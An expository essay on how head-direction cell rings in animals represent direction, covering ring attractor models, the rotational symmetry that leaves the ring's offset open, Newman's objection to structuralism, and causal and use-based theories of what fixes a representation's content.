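# What fixes the direction a head-direction ring represents, and whether tokens do the same for weekday and month circles in language models

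## How head-direction cells represent direction

A head-direction cell is a neuron that fires most when an animal's head points in one particular direction, wherever the animal is and whatever it is doing. James Ranck first described these cells in 1984, in the rat postsubiculum, a region closely linked to the hippocampus. Researchers have since found them in several other parts of the rodent brain and in bats, fish, desert locusts and fruit flies (Mei, Lavian and colleagues, 2026, *A multi-ring shifter network computes head direction in zebrafish*). Together the cells work as an internal compass, and an experimenter can tell which way the animal is facing from which cells are firing.

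The head-direction system differs from a compass in having no universal frame of reference. A compass needle lines up with the Earth's magnetic field everywhere, but experiments have ruled out a sense of that field as the explanation of head-direction firing. *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation* (Ajabi, Keinath and colleagues, 2023) describes the system as anchoring to cues in the animal's surroundings and drifting when there are none.

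### Tuning curves and preferred directions

The classic measurements come from Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990), in *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats. I*. Rats foraged for food pellets in a grey cylinder 76 cm across, curtained off from the rest of the laboratory. The only deliberate landmark was a white card covering 100° of the wall. Each rat wore two small lights, one above the nose and one 8 cm behind it, and an overhead camera recorded the line between them 60 times a second. An electrode recorded the spikes (brief electrical pulses) of a single neuron. After eight minutes, the experimenters sorted head directions into 6° bins and calculated the firing rate in each bin by dividing the number of spikes by the time the head had spent there. A plot of firing rate against head direction is the cell's tuning curve.

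A head-direction cell's firing rate, plotted against head direction, forms a rough triangle on a flat baseline. One cell that Taube and colleagues analysed in detail fired at a low background rate until the head reached about 64°, rose to about 80 spikes a second at 118.5°, and returned to background by about 165°. The angle at the triangle's peak is the cell's preferred direction. Across the 24 cells they studied closely, the triangle's base averaged 83° wide, and the observed peak rates ranged from about 6 to 115 spikes a second. Outside the triangle, most cells fired less than once a second.

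A head-direction cell's preferred direction hardly changes as the rat moves around the floor. Taube and colleagues showed this by dividing the floor into 12 sections and computing a tuning curve for each. If the cell simply fired whenever the card was straight ahead, its preferred direction would differ from section to section, always pointing toward the card. The cells also kept their preferred directions when an experimenter carried the rat by hand, and neither the position of the trunk nor tilting the nose up or down made a difference. Landmarks strongly influence these cells, as described below, but do not trigger them directly.

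A single cell can't specify the head's direction. It fires at the same rate when the head is 20° to the left of its preferred direction as when it is 20° to the right, and it is almost silent over most of the circle. A second cell with a slightly different preferred direction can distinguish the two, and a large enough population covers the whole circle. The preferred directions of the 24 rat cells showed no tendency to cluster. If such cells have triangular tuning curves 83° wide, roughly a quarter of them are active at any moment. Ajabi and colleagues later recorded up to 255 cells at once in the thalamus of mice, using a miniature microscope that detects the flashes of a fluorescent calcium indicator as neurons fire. The preferred directions again covered all 360°. A decoder (a statistical procedure that estimates heading from the pattern of firing) had a median error of about 6°.

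### The ring attractor

For convenience, we can draw the cells in a circle, each at its preferred direction. The active cells then form one cluster, and the peak of that cluster is the bump. In mammals, the cells are not physically arranged in this circle. Taube and colleagues twice recorded two head-direction cells on the same electrode, and the pair's preferred directions were 96° apart in one case and 150° apart in the other. Ajabi and colleagues found no orderly layout in the mouse thalamus either.

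When head-direction cells change their preferred directions, they shift together, so the angles between them stay fixed. In the mid-1990s, Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues reviewed the recordings made up to then in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*. Whenever experimenters had recorded two head-direction cells at once, anything that shifted the preferred direction of one had shifted the other by the same amount. In one session, a cell's preferred direction shifted from west to south-south-west over a few minutes, and a neighbouring cell on the same electrode shifted with it.

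Skaggs and colleagues explained this with a type of network now called a ring attractor. An attractor is a state that a network settles into and returns to after a small disturbance.

1. Cells close together on the ring excite one another strongly, and cells far apart inhibit one another.
2. Only one bump can survive. If two clusters of cells become active on opposite sides of the ring, each suppresses the other, and the one with a slight advantage grows until its rival falls silent.
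3. The bump can rest anywhere. The pattern of connections is the same all the way round, so no position is more comfortable than another. Small irregularities do little harm, but large ones would leave a few favoured spots where the bump tends to stick.
4. Turning signals push the bump round. Next to each head-direction cell sits a "rotation cell" for right turns and another for left turns. A right-turn cell fires only if it receives input both from its head-direction cell and from the vestibular system, the balance organs of the inner ear, reporting a turn to the right. It then excites the head-direction cells just to the right of the bump. The bump shifts, a new set of rotation cells comes into play, and the movement continues for as long as the head turns.

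A faster turn produces a stronger vestibular signal, which moves the bump faster. If the push is the right strength, the bump travels round the ring at the same rate as the head turns, in darkness as well as in light. But the strength is never exactly right, and the errors add up, so Skaggs and colleagues added a correction from vision. Their model contains detectors that respond when a given feature, such as the card, appears at a given angle to the head. The connection from a detector to a head-direction cell strengthens when both are strongly active together and weakens when the detector is active and the cell is quiet. After enough experience with a card that stays put, seeing it straight ahead pulls the bump to where it has usually been when the card was straight ahead. If the card's bearing keeps changing, its detectors end up with weak connections to every cell and hardly pull the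 bump at all.

Zhang (1996), in *Representation of spatial orientation by the intrinsic dynamics of the head-direction cell*, proposed a similar model that moves the bump differently. His network has a single ring and no rotation cells. Symmetrical connections hold the bump still. When the animal turns, the connections temporarily become asymmetrical and the bump moves towards the stronger side. Both models share the features that matter most for the question of representation: a bump that can rest at any angle, self-motion to update it and landmarks to correct it.

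In the fruit fly, the ring is visible in the anatomy. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, imaged neurons in the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain, while the fly walked on a ball in front of a display with one vertical stripe. A bump of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned. In darkness, the bump still followed the fly's movements, and it stayed in place when the fly stood still. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes a second group of neurons whose own bump runs ahead of this compass bump when the fly turns faster than 30° a second, as one would expect if these neurons use turning signals to push the compass bump along.

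Mei and colleagues tested which mechanism other animals use by looking for a difference in single cells. Rotation cells must fire more when the animal turns one way than the other, whereas the cells of Zhang's original network need not. The researchers first tried the test on 14 flies, in which the cell types are already known from anatomy, and it identified the two kinds of rotation cell with about 80% accuracy. They then applied it to recordings from 27 zebrafish, whose head-direction cells had appeared to form a single ring, and found three rings in the same tissue, two of them made up of rotation cells. These results favour the design of Skaggs and colleagues in two distantly related species but leave the question open for mammals. Neither classic model is complete, since many cells in both species also fire more the faster the animal turns, whichever way it goes.

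Not every cell with a preferred direction belongs to a ring attractor. In *Non-rhythmic head-direction cells in the parahippocampal region are not constrained by attractor*, Kornienko, Latuske and colleagues (2018) recorded 93 head-direction cells in and near the entorhinal cortex, another area linked to the hippocampus, while switching between two patterns of lights on the walls around mice. About a third of the cells lacked the rhythmic firing typical of the region, and when the lights changed, the preferred directions of these cells often shifted by different amounts. The ring attractor explains the classic head-direction cells well, and from here on "the ring" refers to those cells.

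### The offset

To compare the bump with the world one needs a zero on each side. Mark some point on the ring as 0° and choose some direction in the room, say towards the card, as 0°. The offset is the angle between the two readings:

bump position = direction + offset (mod 360°)

"Mod 360°" means subtracting 360° whenever the sum goes past a full turn. If the offset is 90°, the bump sits at 90° when the animal faces the card (0°) and at 120° when the animal faces 30°. When the animal faces 300°, the sum is 390°, so the bump sits at 30°. While the offset stays the same, the bump moves by the same angle as the head, and anyone who knows the offset can read the direction from the ring.

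Papers define this offset differently. *Multimodal cue integration and learning in a neural representation of head direction* puts a minus sign in front of the fly's heading because the bump, seen from behind the head, moves clockwise as the fly turns counterclockwise. Ajabi and colleagues subtract the decoded heading from the measured one. They train the decoder on the opening minutes of each session, so their offset starts near zero by construction. These differences don't affect the main questions, which are whether the offset stays constant and what keeps it constant.

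The ring attractor does not favor any position for the bump. When an animal enters a new place, its bump starts wherever earlier activity left it, and any other starting point would have worked as well. Seelig and Jayaraman found that each fly had its own offset between the bump and the stripe, and that in some flies the offset changed from one trial to the next, though seldom within a trial. *Coordination through Inhibition* notes that the bump can start a trial at a random place on the ellipsoid body. Two flies looking at the same stripe from the same angle can therefore have their bumps on opposite sides of the ring and still both keep track of direction.

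Once the animal has settled in, landmarks keep the offset steady. Ajabi and colleagues showed mice a single white stripe on a dark circular screen and switched it off for two minutes at a time. The offset stayed constant while the stripe was on. In the dark, it drifted further over time, and the total activity of the cells dropped. If the stripe reappeared in a different place, the bump usually moved to match it, so landmarks can also change the offset. In the fly, changes in the strength of connections between neurons store the pairing of scene and ring.

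### Content, correctness and structural correspondence

So far we have used the word "represent" loosely, but philosophers use it in a stricter sense. The content of a representation is what it represents. On a street map, a blue line represents the river and a cross represents the church. In the same way, the content of an internal state, such as a bump at 90°, would be some condition of the world, such as the head pointing towards the card.

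Anything that represents something can be correct or mistaken. A map that shows a bridge where there is none is mistaken, but a coffee stain that crosses the river at the same spot is not, because it doesn't represent a bridge. Similarly, when a mouse's offset drifts by 40° in the dark, we naturally say that its head-direction system is wrong, which assumes that each bump position was supposed to match a particular direction. If a bump position simply stood for whatever direction currently accompanied it, the system would never be wrong, however far the offset drifted.

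In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) defines a structural correspondence as a way of assigning internal states to outside items so that a pattern of relations among the states preserves a pattern of relations among the items. On a town map, for example, the cross that marks the church lies between the station and the river, just as the church does in the town. The two sets of relations can be of different kinds. In the mouse, two cells are "close" on the ring because of how they connect and fire together, wherever they lie in the tissue, and this closeness corresponds to a small angle between two directions in the room. Bump positions 30° apart correspond to head directions 30° apart, all the way around the ring.

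Structural correspondence alone is not enough for representation because, as Williams points out, such correspondences are everywhere. If it were enough, almost any structure would represent almost anything. Cracks in a pavement, for example, may match the streets of some town without being a map of it. Most philosophers who favour the approach therefore also require the system to exploit the correspondence, meaning that its success at a task depends on how well its internal structure matches the relevant items outside. A walker who uses a street map to find the station exploits the match between the map and the town. Williams's example from the brain is the place cells of the hippocampus, which fire when the animal is at a particular location. Cells for adjacent places are strongly connected, and in several models of route planning the animal finds a short route to a goal by running through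 those connections before it sets out.

A head-direction ring can be turned by any angle and still match the directions around the animal. Similarly, a map of a round square with identical, unnamed streets leaving it at equal angles still matches the town after the map is turned by one street. Measuring the offset shows which bump position currently goes with which direction, but not whether that pairing is correct. It therefore doesn't explain what makes a bump position stand for one direction and not another.

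## What the structure of a ring leaves open

### Eight cells and two offsets

In this example, a ring has only eight head-direction cells, numbered 1 to 8 and spaced 45° apart, with cell 1 at 0° on the ring. Headings run clockwise from north, so east is 90° and a right turn adds to the heading. A rat starts out facing north and makes four turns. The table shows which cell is at the peak of the bump after each turn, first with an offset of 0° and then with an offset of 90°.

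| Turn | Heading afterwards | Offset 0° | Offset 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | north, 0° | cell 1 | cell 3 |
| 90° right | east, 90° | cell 3 | cell 5 |
| 45° right | south-east, 135° | cell 4 | cell 6 |
| 90° left | north-east, 45° | cell 2 | cell 4 |
| 135° left | west, 270° | cell 7 | cell 1 |

The bump makes the same movements in both columns: two cells forward, one forward, two back, three back. The offset drops out whenever we subtract one bump position from another:

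(second direction + offset) − (first direction + offset) = second direction − first direction

The two columns record the turns equally well, but cell 3 corresponds to east in one and north in the other. Someone who had only the right-hand column, without its headings, couldn't tell whether it came from a rat with an offset of 90° that began facing north or one with an offset of 0° that began facing east. Eight starting directions fit the record, each with its own offset. The wiring doesn't settle the direction either, because it is the same all the way round. Any description of cell 3's place in the ring is equally true of cell 7.

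This evenness is useful to the animal. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Principle of Isomorphism* that a task's mathematical structure constrains the shape of the neural activity that supports it, and they give head direction as the simplest case. Turns add up to the same total in any order and no direction is special, so a circle suits the task.

### Which changes preserve the structure

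Distance on a circle means the shorter way round, so cells 1 and 8 are 45° apart. Only rotations, which add the same angle to every position, and reflections, which flip the ring over, leave every distance unchanged. With eight evenly spaced points, cell 1 can go in any of eight places. Cell 3, which is 90° from cell 1, must then go 90° to one side of it or the other, and once both are placed, every remaining cell has only one place that keeps its distances right. That makes sixteen arrangements, eight of them rotations and eight reflections. Mathematicians call the full set a dihedral group and the rotations alone a cyclic group. So if one way of pairing the cells with eight directions gets all the distances right, fifteen others do too.

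Half of these are mirror images. Under one of them, cells 1, 2 and 3 stand for north, north-west and west. The distances are all correct, but when the rat turns right the bump moves from cell 1 to cell 2, which under this pairing stands for a left turn. The rotation cells that Skaggs and colleagues proposed rule this out, because they tie right turns to one way round the ring and left turns to the other. Pairings must now preserve signed differences, in which right counts as plus and left as minus. If f is such a pairing, then

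f(x) − f(y) = x − y for all positions x and y

and so f(x) − x has the same value everywhere. In other words, f adds one constant angle. The mirror images have gone and every rotation remains.

The wiring can fix the ring's handedness only because the turning signals come from the balance organs. If we flipped the ring and also swapped the two sets of rotation cells, all the relations inside the network would stay the same. So even handedness depends on a connection to something outside the ring, though that connection is permanent and landmarks cannot shift it.

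Seven evenly spaced points on a circle, such as the days of the week, can be rotated onto themselves in seven ways, in steps of about 51.4°. Twelve evenly spaced points have twelve such rotations. Uneven spacing lowers the number. If one of the seven points moves a few degrees towards its neighbour, only the 0° rotation still maps the points onto themselves. Finding out whether a given set of calendar words has the full symmetry therefore requires measuring their spacing.

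When there are few cells, rotating their preferred directions together can change the similarities between activity patterns. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) analyse such a rotation in four model neurons spaced 90° apart, each responding over half the circle. A readout rotated to match still recovers the stimulus perfectly at every angle. But the similarity between the patterns for two stimuli 90° apart, calculated by multiplying each neuron's two responses and adding the results, is zero when the stimuli line up with preferred directions and rises to one half when they fall midway between them. The similarities are preserved exactly only when the rotation moves each cell's preferred direction onto another's. With hundreds of overlapping cells, as in a real head-direction system, these changes should be small.

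### A set without a zero

A set like this, in which the difference between any two members is fixed but no member is the zero, is called a torsor. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) gives the formal definition, which places two conditions on a group of moves acting on a set. For any two members, some move must take the first to the second, and only the move that does nothing may leave any member where it was. Together, these conditions mean that exactly one move takes the first member to the second.

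Their example is the twelve months. With January as the base point, each month is numbered by how many steps it comes after January, so April is 3 and June is 5. With October as the base point, April is 6 and June is 8. June comes two months after April either way.

Turns have a natural zero, which is not turning at all, and they can be added: 90° right and then 45° right makes 135° right. Directions have no natural zero. Subtracting north from east gives a turn, and adding a turn to north gives another direction, but "north plus east" is undefined until someone chooses a zero direction. Positions on the ring and directions in the room both form torsors, so the equation for the offset needed an arbitrary zero on each side.

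Under this definition, pairing one cell with a direction would be enough to fix the rest. If cell 3 goes with east, then cell 4 has to go with south-east, cell 5 with south, and so on round the ring.

### Newman's objection

The structure of a ring leaves its rotation open. This problem resembles the mathematician Max Newman's objection to Bertrand Russell, but the two are separate. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about that world.

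*Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) says that two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that a relation holds between two members of one system exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners. Newman illustrates this with a group of people and a map of their acquaintance, which has a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. In a footnote, he imagines four people who each know exactly two of the others, so their map is four dots round a circle.

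If we drop the information that the relation is acquaintance, we claim only that *some* relation arranges these four people in a ring. That is true of any four things, because we can imagine them in a circle and define a relation that holds between neighbours. So we learn only that there are four people.

Newman thinks we could not save Russell by counting only "real" relations and excluding those made up by listing pairs, because trivial but real relations are too easy to find. If we name four events with letters, some Roman and some Greek, then having names from different alphabets is a real relation between them. His own solution is to admit that we know at least one relation directly, that of events happening next to each other.

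Newman's objection would apply to the ring if we knew only that some relation among some eight things matches it. If we also know that the things are head directions in this room and that the relation is the angle from one to another, with left and right distinguished, the structure excludes all but eight of the 40,320 ways to pair eight cells with eight directions. That is a lot of information, but it still leaves the rotation open. Similarly, in Newman's own example of four acquaintances, eight of the 24 ways to assign the dots to the people preserve who knows whom.

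Lutz (2017), *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On one, we know only how many objects there are. On the other, we know how the objects are related but not which object is which. The second is much closer to the position of someone who has the ring and wants to know which cell goes with north.

### The two square roots of −1

Structuralist philosophers of mathematics have argued over a similar case. They hold that a number is a position in a structure, and realists among them hold that such positions are genuine objects. John Burgess in 1999 and Jukka Keränen in 2001 pointed out that this causes trouble when a structure is symmetrical. Button (2006), in *Realistic structuralism's identity crisis*, lists several examples, of which the best known is i, a square root of −1. The number −i is also a square root of −1, and if we replace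 i with −i throughout a true equation of complex arithmetic, the equation stays true:

(2 + 3i)(1 − i) = 5 + i

(2 − 3i)(1 + i) = 5 − i

i and −i therefore share all their structural properties. If a number were nothing more than those properties, i and −i would be the same number, but they are not.

Another of Button's examples, the plane of ordinary geometry, is closer to the ring. Every point in the plane has the same structural properties as every other. Sliding the plane moves every point, as rotating the ring moves every cell. Swapping i with −i, by contrast, leaves the real numbers in place, much as flipping the ring about the line through cells 1 and 5 leaves those two cells in place.

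James Ladyman replied in 2005 that relations can distinguish such positions. Adding i to −i gives zero, but adding i to itself does not. Likewise, a cell on the ring is 45° from its neighbour and 0° from itself, so the structure has eight positions, not one. The reply works for a ring, though Button shows that it fails for certain simpler structures, such as two points with no relation between them.

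Someone can know that a ring has eight positions without being able to refer to a particular one. *What i and -i could not be* notes that a complete structural description of i also describes −i. Shapiro, in *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism*, accepts this and suggests that "i" works like a parameter in a proof, as when someone writes "let a be one of the two roots". Mathematicians can leave the choice of root open because their theorems would be the same either way. The choice does matter for a rat, which may walk away from its food if it pairs the ring's positions with the wrong directions.

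### Could differences be all that the ring represents?

One could still apply Shapiro's idea to the ring. Perhaps no bump position stands for north or any other direction, and the ring represents only turns and differences between headings. On this view the ring isn't missing any information, because there is no fact about which cell stands for north.

I think the view is stronger than it first looks, and it can account for error. When a mouse's offset drifts by 40° in the dark, the ring's estimate of how far the mouse has turned since the light went out is off by 40°. We can describe this error without mentioning any direction in the room.

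Differences are also enough for some demanding behaviour. A rat can find its way home, for example, without its ring representing north, south, east or west. Suppose it leaves its nest and walks 10 metres with its bump at 90°, then turns 90° right and walks another 10 metres with its bump at 180°. On the ring, it has travelled towards 135°, so its nest lies towards 315°, and it has to turn 315° − 180° = 135° to the right to face it. If the bump had started at 0°, the nest would lie towards 225° and the turn would still be 225° − 90° = 135°.

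Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that if all directions are equally common, and the task and the measure of error are both symmetric under rotation, then turning the code and the readout's answers by the same angle does not change the average error. If the right answer stays the same when all directions rotate together, as it does for "how far have I turned?", the readout needs no adjustment.

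The view also has support in philosophy. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis defends Russell by arguing that Newman never showed purely structural knowledge to be uninformative. Votsis adds that such knowledge may be the most we can hope for. In the philosophy of physics, a position called Sophistication holds that two models related by a symmetry represent the same physical possibility. Gomes (2024) defends a version of it in *Representational conventions and invariant structure*. By the same reasoning, rings with offsets of 0° and 90° would be two notations for one representation.

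A change in offset causes errors when an animal needs to face a particular direction. Suppose a rat finds food at the east wall while its offset is 0°, so its bump is at 90° when it faces the food. Overnight the offset changes to 90°. The next day the rat turns until its bump is at 90° again, but it is now facing north and ends up at the wrong wall, even though the ring tracked every turn correctly on both days.

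Someone who thinks the ring represents only differences between headings can reply that it got one difference wrong, because it puts the angle between yesterday's heading at the food and today's heading at 0° when the angle is really 90°. This is a fair reply, but it relies on more than the ring's structure. It picks out a direction in the room by a particular past event, finding the food, and nothing in the ring's structure singles out that event. The event is therefore serving as an anchor. The reply also doesn't help with an animal that has an inborn tendency to head south on its first journey, since it has no earlier southward heading to compare with.

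Gomes raises a related worry about physics, that even if models that differ by a symmetry represent the same possibility, we still need a way to pick out the same thing in two possibilities. Otherwise we could not make sense of the claim that the Earth might have been closer to the Sun. He proposes that physicists adopt "representational conventions", such as measuring positions from the centre of mass, and stresses that many conventions would work. But a rat's error at the wrong wall cannot depend on a convention that an observer picks afterwards. If the rat was mistaken, something must already have made yesterday's 90° and today's 90° count as the same direction.

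The relations-only view therefore works for the ring by itself and for tasks like getting home. To account for an animal that faces the wrong wall, it also needs a particular thing or event from which the differences are measured.

### Does a wider structure remove the symmetry?

A structuralist might answer that we have been looking at too small a structure. The ring connects to place cells, to the circuits that control movement and to cells that respond to sights. Rotating the ring alone preserves all the relations inside it but may disturb its relations with everything else.

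Adding structure sometimes fixes the offset. Suppose the eight-cell ring has a ninth cell that connects only to cell 3, and the rat has a nest to its east. A good pairing must now match the ninth cell with the nest and cell 3 with east. Only two of the sixteen pairings that preserve distances do this, and the turning signals rule out one of them because it is a mirror image, which leaves a single pairing. Similarly, people could once measure only differences in temperature, until the discovery of absolute zero gave the scale a starting point that nobody had to choose.

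The reply succeeds here because the wider structure is asymmetric in both the brain and the world. Asymmetry in the brain alone would not be enough. Real head-direction cells differ a good deal in their peak firing rates, and an experimenter could use these differences to tell cells apart. But directions have no property that corresponds to a high peak rate, so the differences don't favour any one pairing of cells with directions. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that random noise in the firing also leaves the symmetry intact, as long as the noise depends on direction only through the cells' normal responses. Noise that depended on the absolute direction itself would break the symmetry.

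Uneven behaviour could rule out more rotations. The proof assumes that all directions are equally common, but a rat that lives in a corridor mostly faces one of two opposite ways. If a good pairing must match the bump's most common positions with the rat's most common headings, two rotations remain, 180° apart. If the rat faces one end of the corridor more than the other, only one remains. Partial symmetry in the surroundings has a similar effect. An empty square room with four identical walls leaves four rotations.

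In other cases the wider structure doesn't fix the offset, because everything in it can rotate together. For example, a second ring could track the direction in which the rat is walking, with fixed connections to the first. The connections would fix the difference between the two rings' offsets, but adding 30° to both would leave that difference unchanged. Joining more rings in this way would still leave one shared rotation free. The circuits for turning the body don't fix the offset either. "Turn 30° to the right" is the same command whichever way the rat is facing, so connecting the ring to these circuits constrains only differences between directions, not which direction counts as zero.

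A task requires a particular offset only once the wiring from the ring to the legs is in place. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out that when a task breaks the symmetry, the rotation affects performance. Walking east to the nest is such a task. But suppose activity in one cell of the ring makes the rat walk forward. If that cell is cell 3, the rat reaches the nest with an offset of 0°, and if it is cell 5, with an offset of 90°. Both arrangements work equally well, so we could have rotated the offset and the wiring together.

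Even a lopsided structure can fit the world in more than one way. Suppose there is a stream to the north and a nest to the east. The ring with its ninth cell fits just as well if we pair the ninth cell with the stream and cell 3 with north. Adding a tenth cell, connected only to cell 1, removes this alternative. Going from cell 1 to cell 3 is a right turn, as is going from the stream to the nest, so swapping the stream and the nest would turn right into left.

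But many other pairs of things lie 90° apart, and the ten cells fit those too. A richer network would fit fewer, and a sufficiently rich one might fit only one arrangement in a given room. Even that network would not fix directions relative to anything outside the room, since rotating the whole room with the rat in it would leave every relation inside unchanged. We would also still need a reason to compare the network with that room, which is a mild form of Newman's problem.

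The wider-structure reply therefore works only if something other than a good fit has already settled what at least one connection links the ring to. Causal contact with a landmark could settle this, as could the success of the behaviour that the ring guides.

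## Rival accounts of what settles the direction represented

Suppose a rat lives in a round enclosure with a white card on its north side and food on its east side. Curtains hide the rest of the laboratory. The rat's ring has eight cells and an offset of 0°, so cell 1 is at the peak of the bump when the rat faces the card, and cell 3 is when it faces the food. An experimenter takes the rat out, moves the card 90° anticlockwise to the west side, and brings the rat back in a covered, slowly spinning box so that it can't keep track of its turns. The food stays where it was. Cell 1 is again at the peak when the rat faces the card, which is now to the west, so the offset has changed from 0° to 90°.

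There are three ways to describe this. The ring may misrepresent the rat's heading, because cell 1 still stands for north and the rat is facing west. Moving the card may have changed what the ring's cells stand for, so that cell 1 now stands for west instead of north. Or cell 1 may have stood for the direction of the card all along, in which case the ring is accurate and its content has not changed. A recording of the cells would look the same whichever description is right, so choosing between them requires a theory of what gives an internal state its content.

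Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, list the conditions that philosophers commonly place on a theory of content. It should allow for misrepresentation, assign determinate contents, fit the way scientists work, and explain content without relying on the notion of meaning. The case of the moved card is a test of the first two together, because a theory on which content follows the current offset gives every bump position a definite content but leaves no room for misrepresentation.

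### Causes and correlations

The simplest causal account is that an internal state represents whatever reliably causes it. A looser version requires only a correlation. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) counts a state as carrying correlational information about a condition if the condition is more probable when the state occurs.

While the card stays in its original place, correlations can't tell us whether cell 1 represents north or the direction of the card. If the rat faces each of eight directions equally often, the chance that it is facing north at a random moment is 1 in 8. When cell 1 is at the peak, that chance rises to nearly 1, so cell 1 carries information about north. But the chance that the rat is facing the card rises by just as much, because the card is to the north. If the experimenter then moves the card at random among eight positions and the bump follows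 it every time, cell 1 still goes with facing the card, but the chance that the rat is facing north when cell 1 is at the peak falls back to 1 in 8.

Information of this kind cannot be false. Egan gives the standard examples in *How to Think about Mental Content*: tree rings indicate a tree's age and smoke indicates fire, but neither can misrepresent anything. She also quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, who argued in 1988 that a system's ability to get things right comes close to meaning only if it can also get things wrong. To allow for error, a causal theorist has to say which causes determine what a state represents.

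Light from the card reaches the retina and excites visual cells, which pull the bump into place. Cell 1 could represent the card or any later stage in this chain. Philosophers usually illustrate the problem with a frog that snaps at passing flies. The cell in the frog's eye that triggers the snap might represent only the pattern of light on the retina, or it might represent something in the world, such as a fly, a piece of food or a small dark moving thing. Similarly, if the rat's cell 1 represents something in the world, that could be the card, the part of the room where the card hangs, or north.

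If only causes settle which direction the ring represents, north is a poor candidate. Head-direction cells do not depend on a magnetic sense, so north affects the ring only because the card happens to hang there. The room is not much better in a curtained enclosure, because the card is the only thing whose movement moves the bump.

Karen Neander's theory also implies that the ring represents direction relative to the card. According to Shea, Neander ties content to the properties an animal causally responds to and can tell apart. One of her arguments concerns malfunction. When a frog snaps at a small dark pellet, its detector is working as it should, so she would not count the snap as an error. Likewise, facing the card on the west side looks to the rat exactly like facing it on the north side, and the rat's eyes and ring are working normally. By this reasoning, cell 1 stands for the direction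 of the card both before and after the move, and the ring makes no mistake. Neander also allows resemblance to supplement causes, so that states can get content from their place in a pattern of relations. Cell 3 would then stand for 90° to the right of the card, even if no landmark had ever been there.

This account allows for some errors. If the lights go out and the bump drifts by 40°, the ring misrepresents the direction of the card. But the card has no effect on the ring while the rat can't see it. The bump's position then depends on the rat's last sighting of the card and the turning signals since. To say that the ring still represents the card's direction, a causal theorist has to count a cause that stopped acting minutes earlier.

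A bigger worry is that a misplaced landmark could never make the ring wrong, even though the rat now runs to the wrong side of the enclosure. Shea rejects the assumption behind this result, that an animal can represent only what it can discriminate. He discusses Paul Pietroski's example of imaginary creatures called kimus, which climb hills at dusk because the red of the sun attracts them. This keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt only in the valleys. Every kimu that encountered a snorf was eaten. Pietroski expected readers to agree that kimus represent redness. Shea gives such intuitions little weight, and thinks that if kimus are simple enough, they represent the snorf-free direction.

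### What makes behaviour succeed

The question about the kimus also arises for real bacteria. Some contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that align the bacterium with the Earth's magnetic field. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, compares two readings of what the magnetosomes represent. On a causal reading, they indicate magnetic north, but this is of no use to the bacterium. On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's reading, what they represent depends on what they do for the organism. They move it away from oxygen-rich water, which is poisonous to it, and natural selection preserved them for this reason. On this reading, their content is therefore something like "this way is away from oxygen". The lecture notes associate Dretske with the causal reading, though Shea groups Dretske's 1988 work with theories that explain content by success.

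Millikan distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer, the system that responds to it. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Vervets run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Each call is true in the circumstances where the listeners' response would help them survive, regardless of what made the other monkey give it.

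In the rat, landmarks and turning signals act as the producer, and the circuits that steer the legs act as the consumer. Before the card moved, the rat had learned to run forward when cell 3 was at the peak. This works only if the rat is facing the food, so cell 3 represents the direction of the food. After the card moves to the west, cell 3 is at the peak when the rat faces north, so the rat runs north and finds no food. On a use-based account, the ring misrepresents the direction the rat is facing, although every part of it worked properly.

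If the food had moved with the card, the rat would have found it. Suppose the experimenter had trained the rat with the card in many places and always put the food 90° to the card's right. Then direction relative to the card would explain the rat's success, and the ring would be correct after the move. So two rats with identical rings, facing the same way in the same enclosure, could differ in whether their rings are mistaken, because their training differed.

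### How Shea combines structure and correlation

Shea also explains content by success, but he says more about how internal states produce that success. He starts with task functions, his term for outcomes that an animal can reach from many starting points and that it keeps producing because, in the past, natural selection favored them, learning reinforced them or they helped keep the animal alive. Getting to the food is one of the rat's task functions.

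A structural correspondence contributes to content, on Shea's theory, when three conditions hold:

1. The system's processing responds in a systematic way to the relation among the internal states.
2. The matching relation in the world matters for the task.
3. The correspondence directly explains how the system performs the task, without relying on some further correspondence to do the explaining.

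A ring can satisfy all three conditions in the dark. Turning signals move the bump around the ring by a number of cells, the angle between two headings matters for reaching the food, and the match between the bump's movement and that angle explains why the rat can still run in the correct direction. A movement of two cells clockwise then represents a 90° turn to the right.

But these conditions don't determine the rotation, since they give content only to relations between bump positions. Shea notes that when nothing else settles which items the internal states refer to, we need to compare how accurate the correspondence would be if we permuted those items. This comparison doesn't help on an evenly spaced ring, because every rotation is equally accurate.

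In most of Shea's examples, correlation settles what is represented. A place cell in the rat's hippocampus represents a certain location because it fires there and the rat uses its firing to do something appropriate there. The connections between place cells then represent how close the locations are. Once some cells represent locations, a new cell with no sensitivity to location of its own would represent one because of its connections to them, just as an unlabelled dot on a map represents a place because of its position among the other marks. On a head-direction ring, one cell's correlation with a direction would be enough to settle which directions the other cells represent.

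Shea's discussion of a driverless car invented by the philosopher Robert Cummins shows why the starting point matters. The car has no sensors. A pin runs along a slot in a card and steers the front wheels, so the car turns right wherever the slot lies to the right of centre. As the car moves forward, its wheels draw the card past the pin. If the slot's bends match the track's, the car reaches the end without hitting the sides, provided the pin starts in the right place. A car that starts halfway along the track with its pin at the beginning of the slot will crash, even though the slot still matches the track. Shea therefore imagines adding a mechanism that sets the pin according to where the car starts. Landmarks do the same for the bump in the rat.

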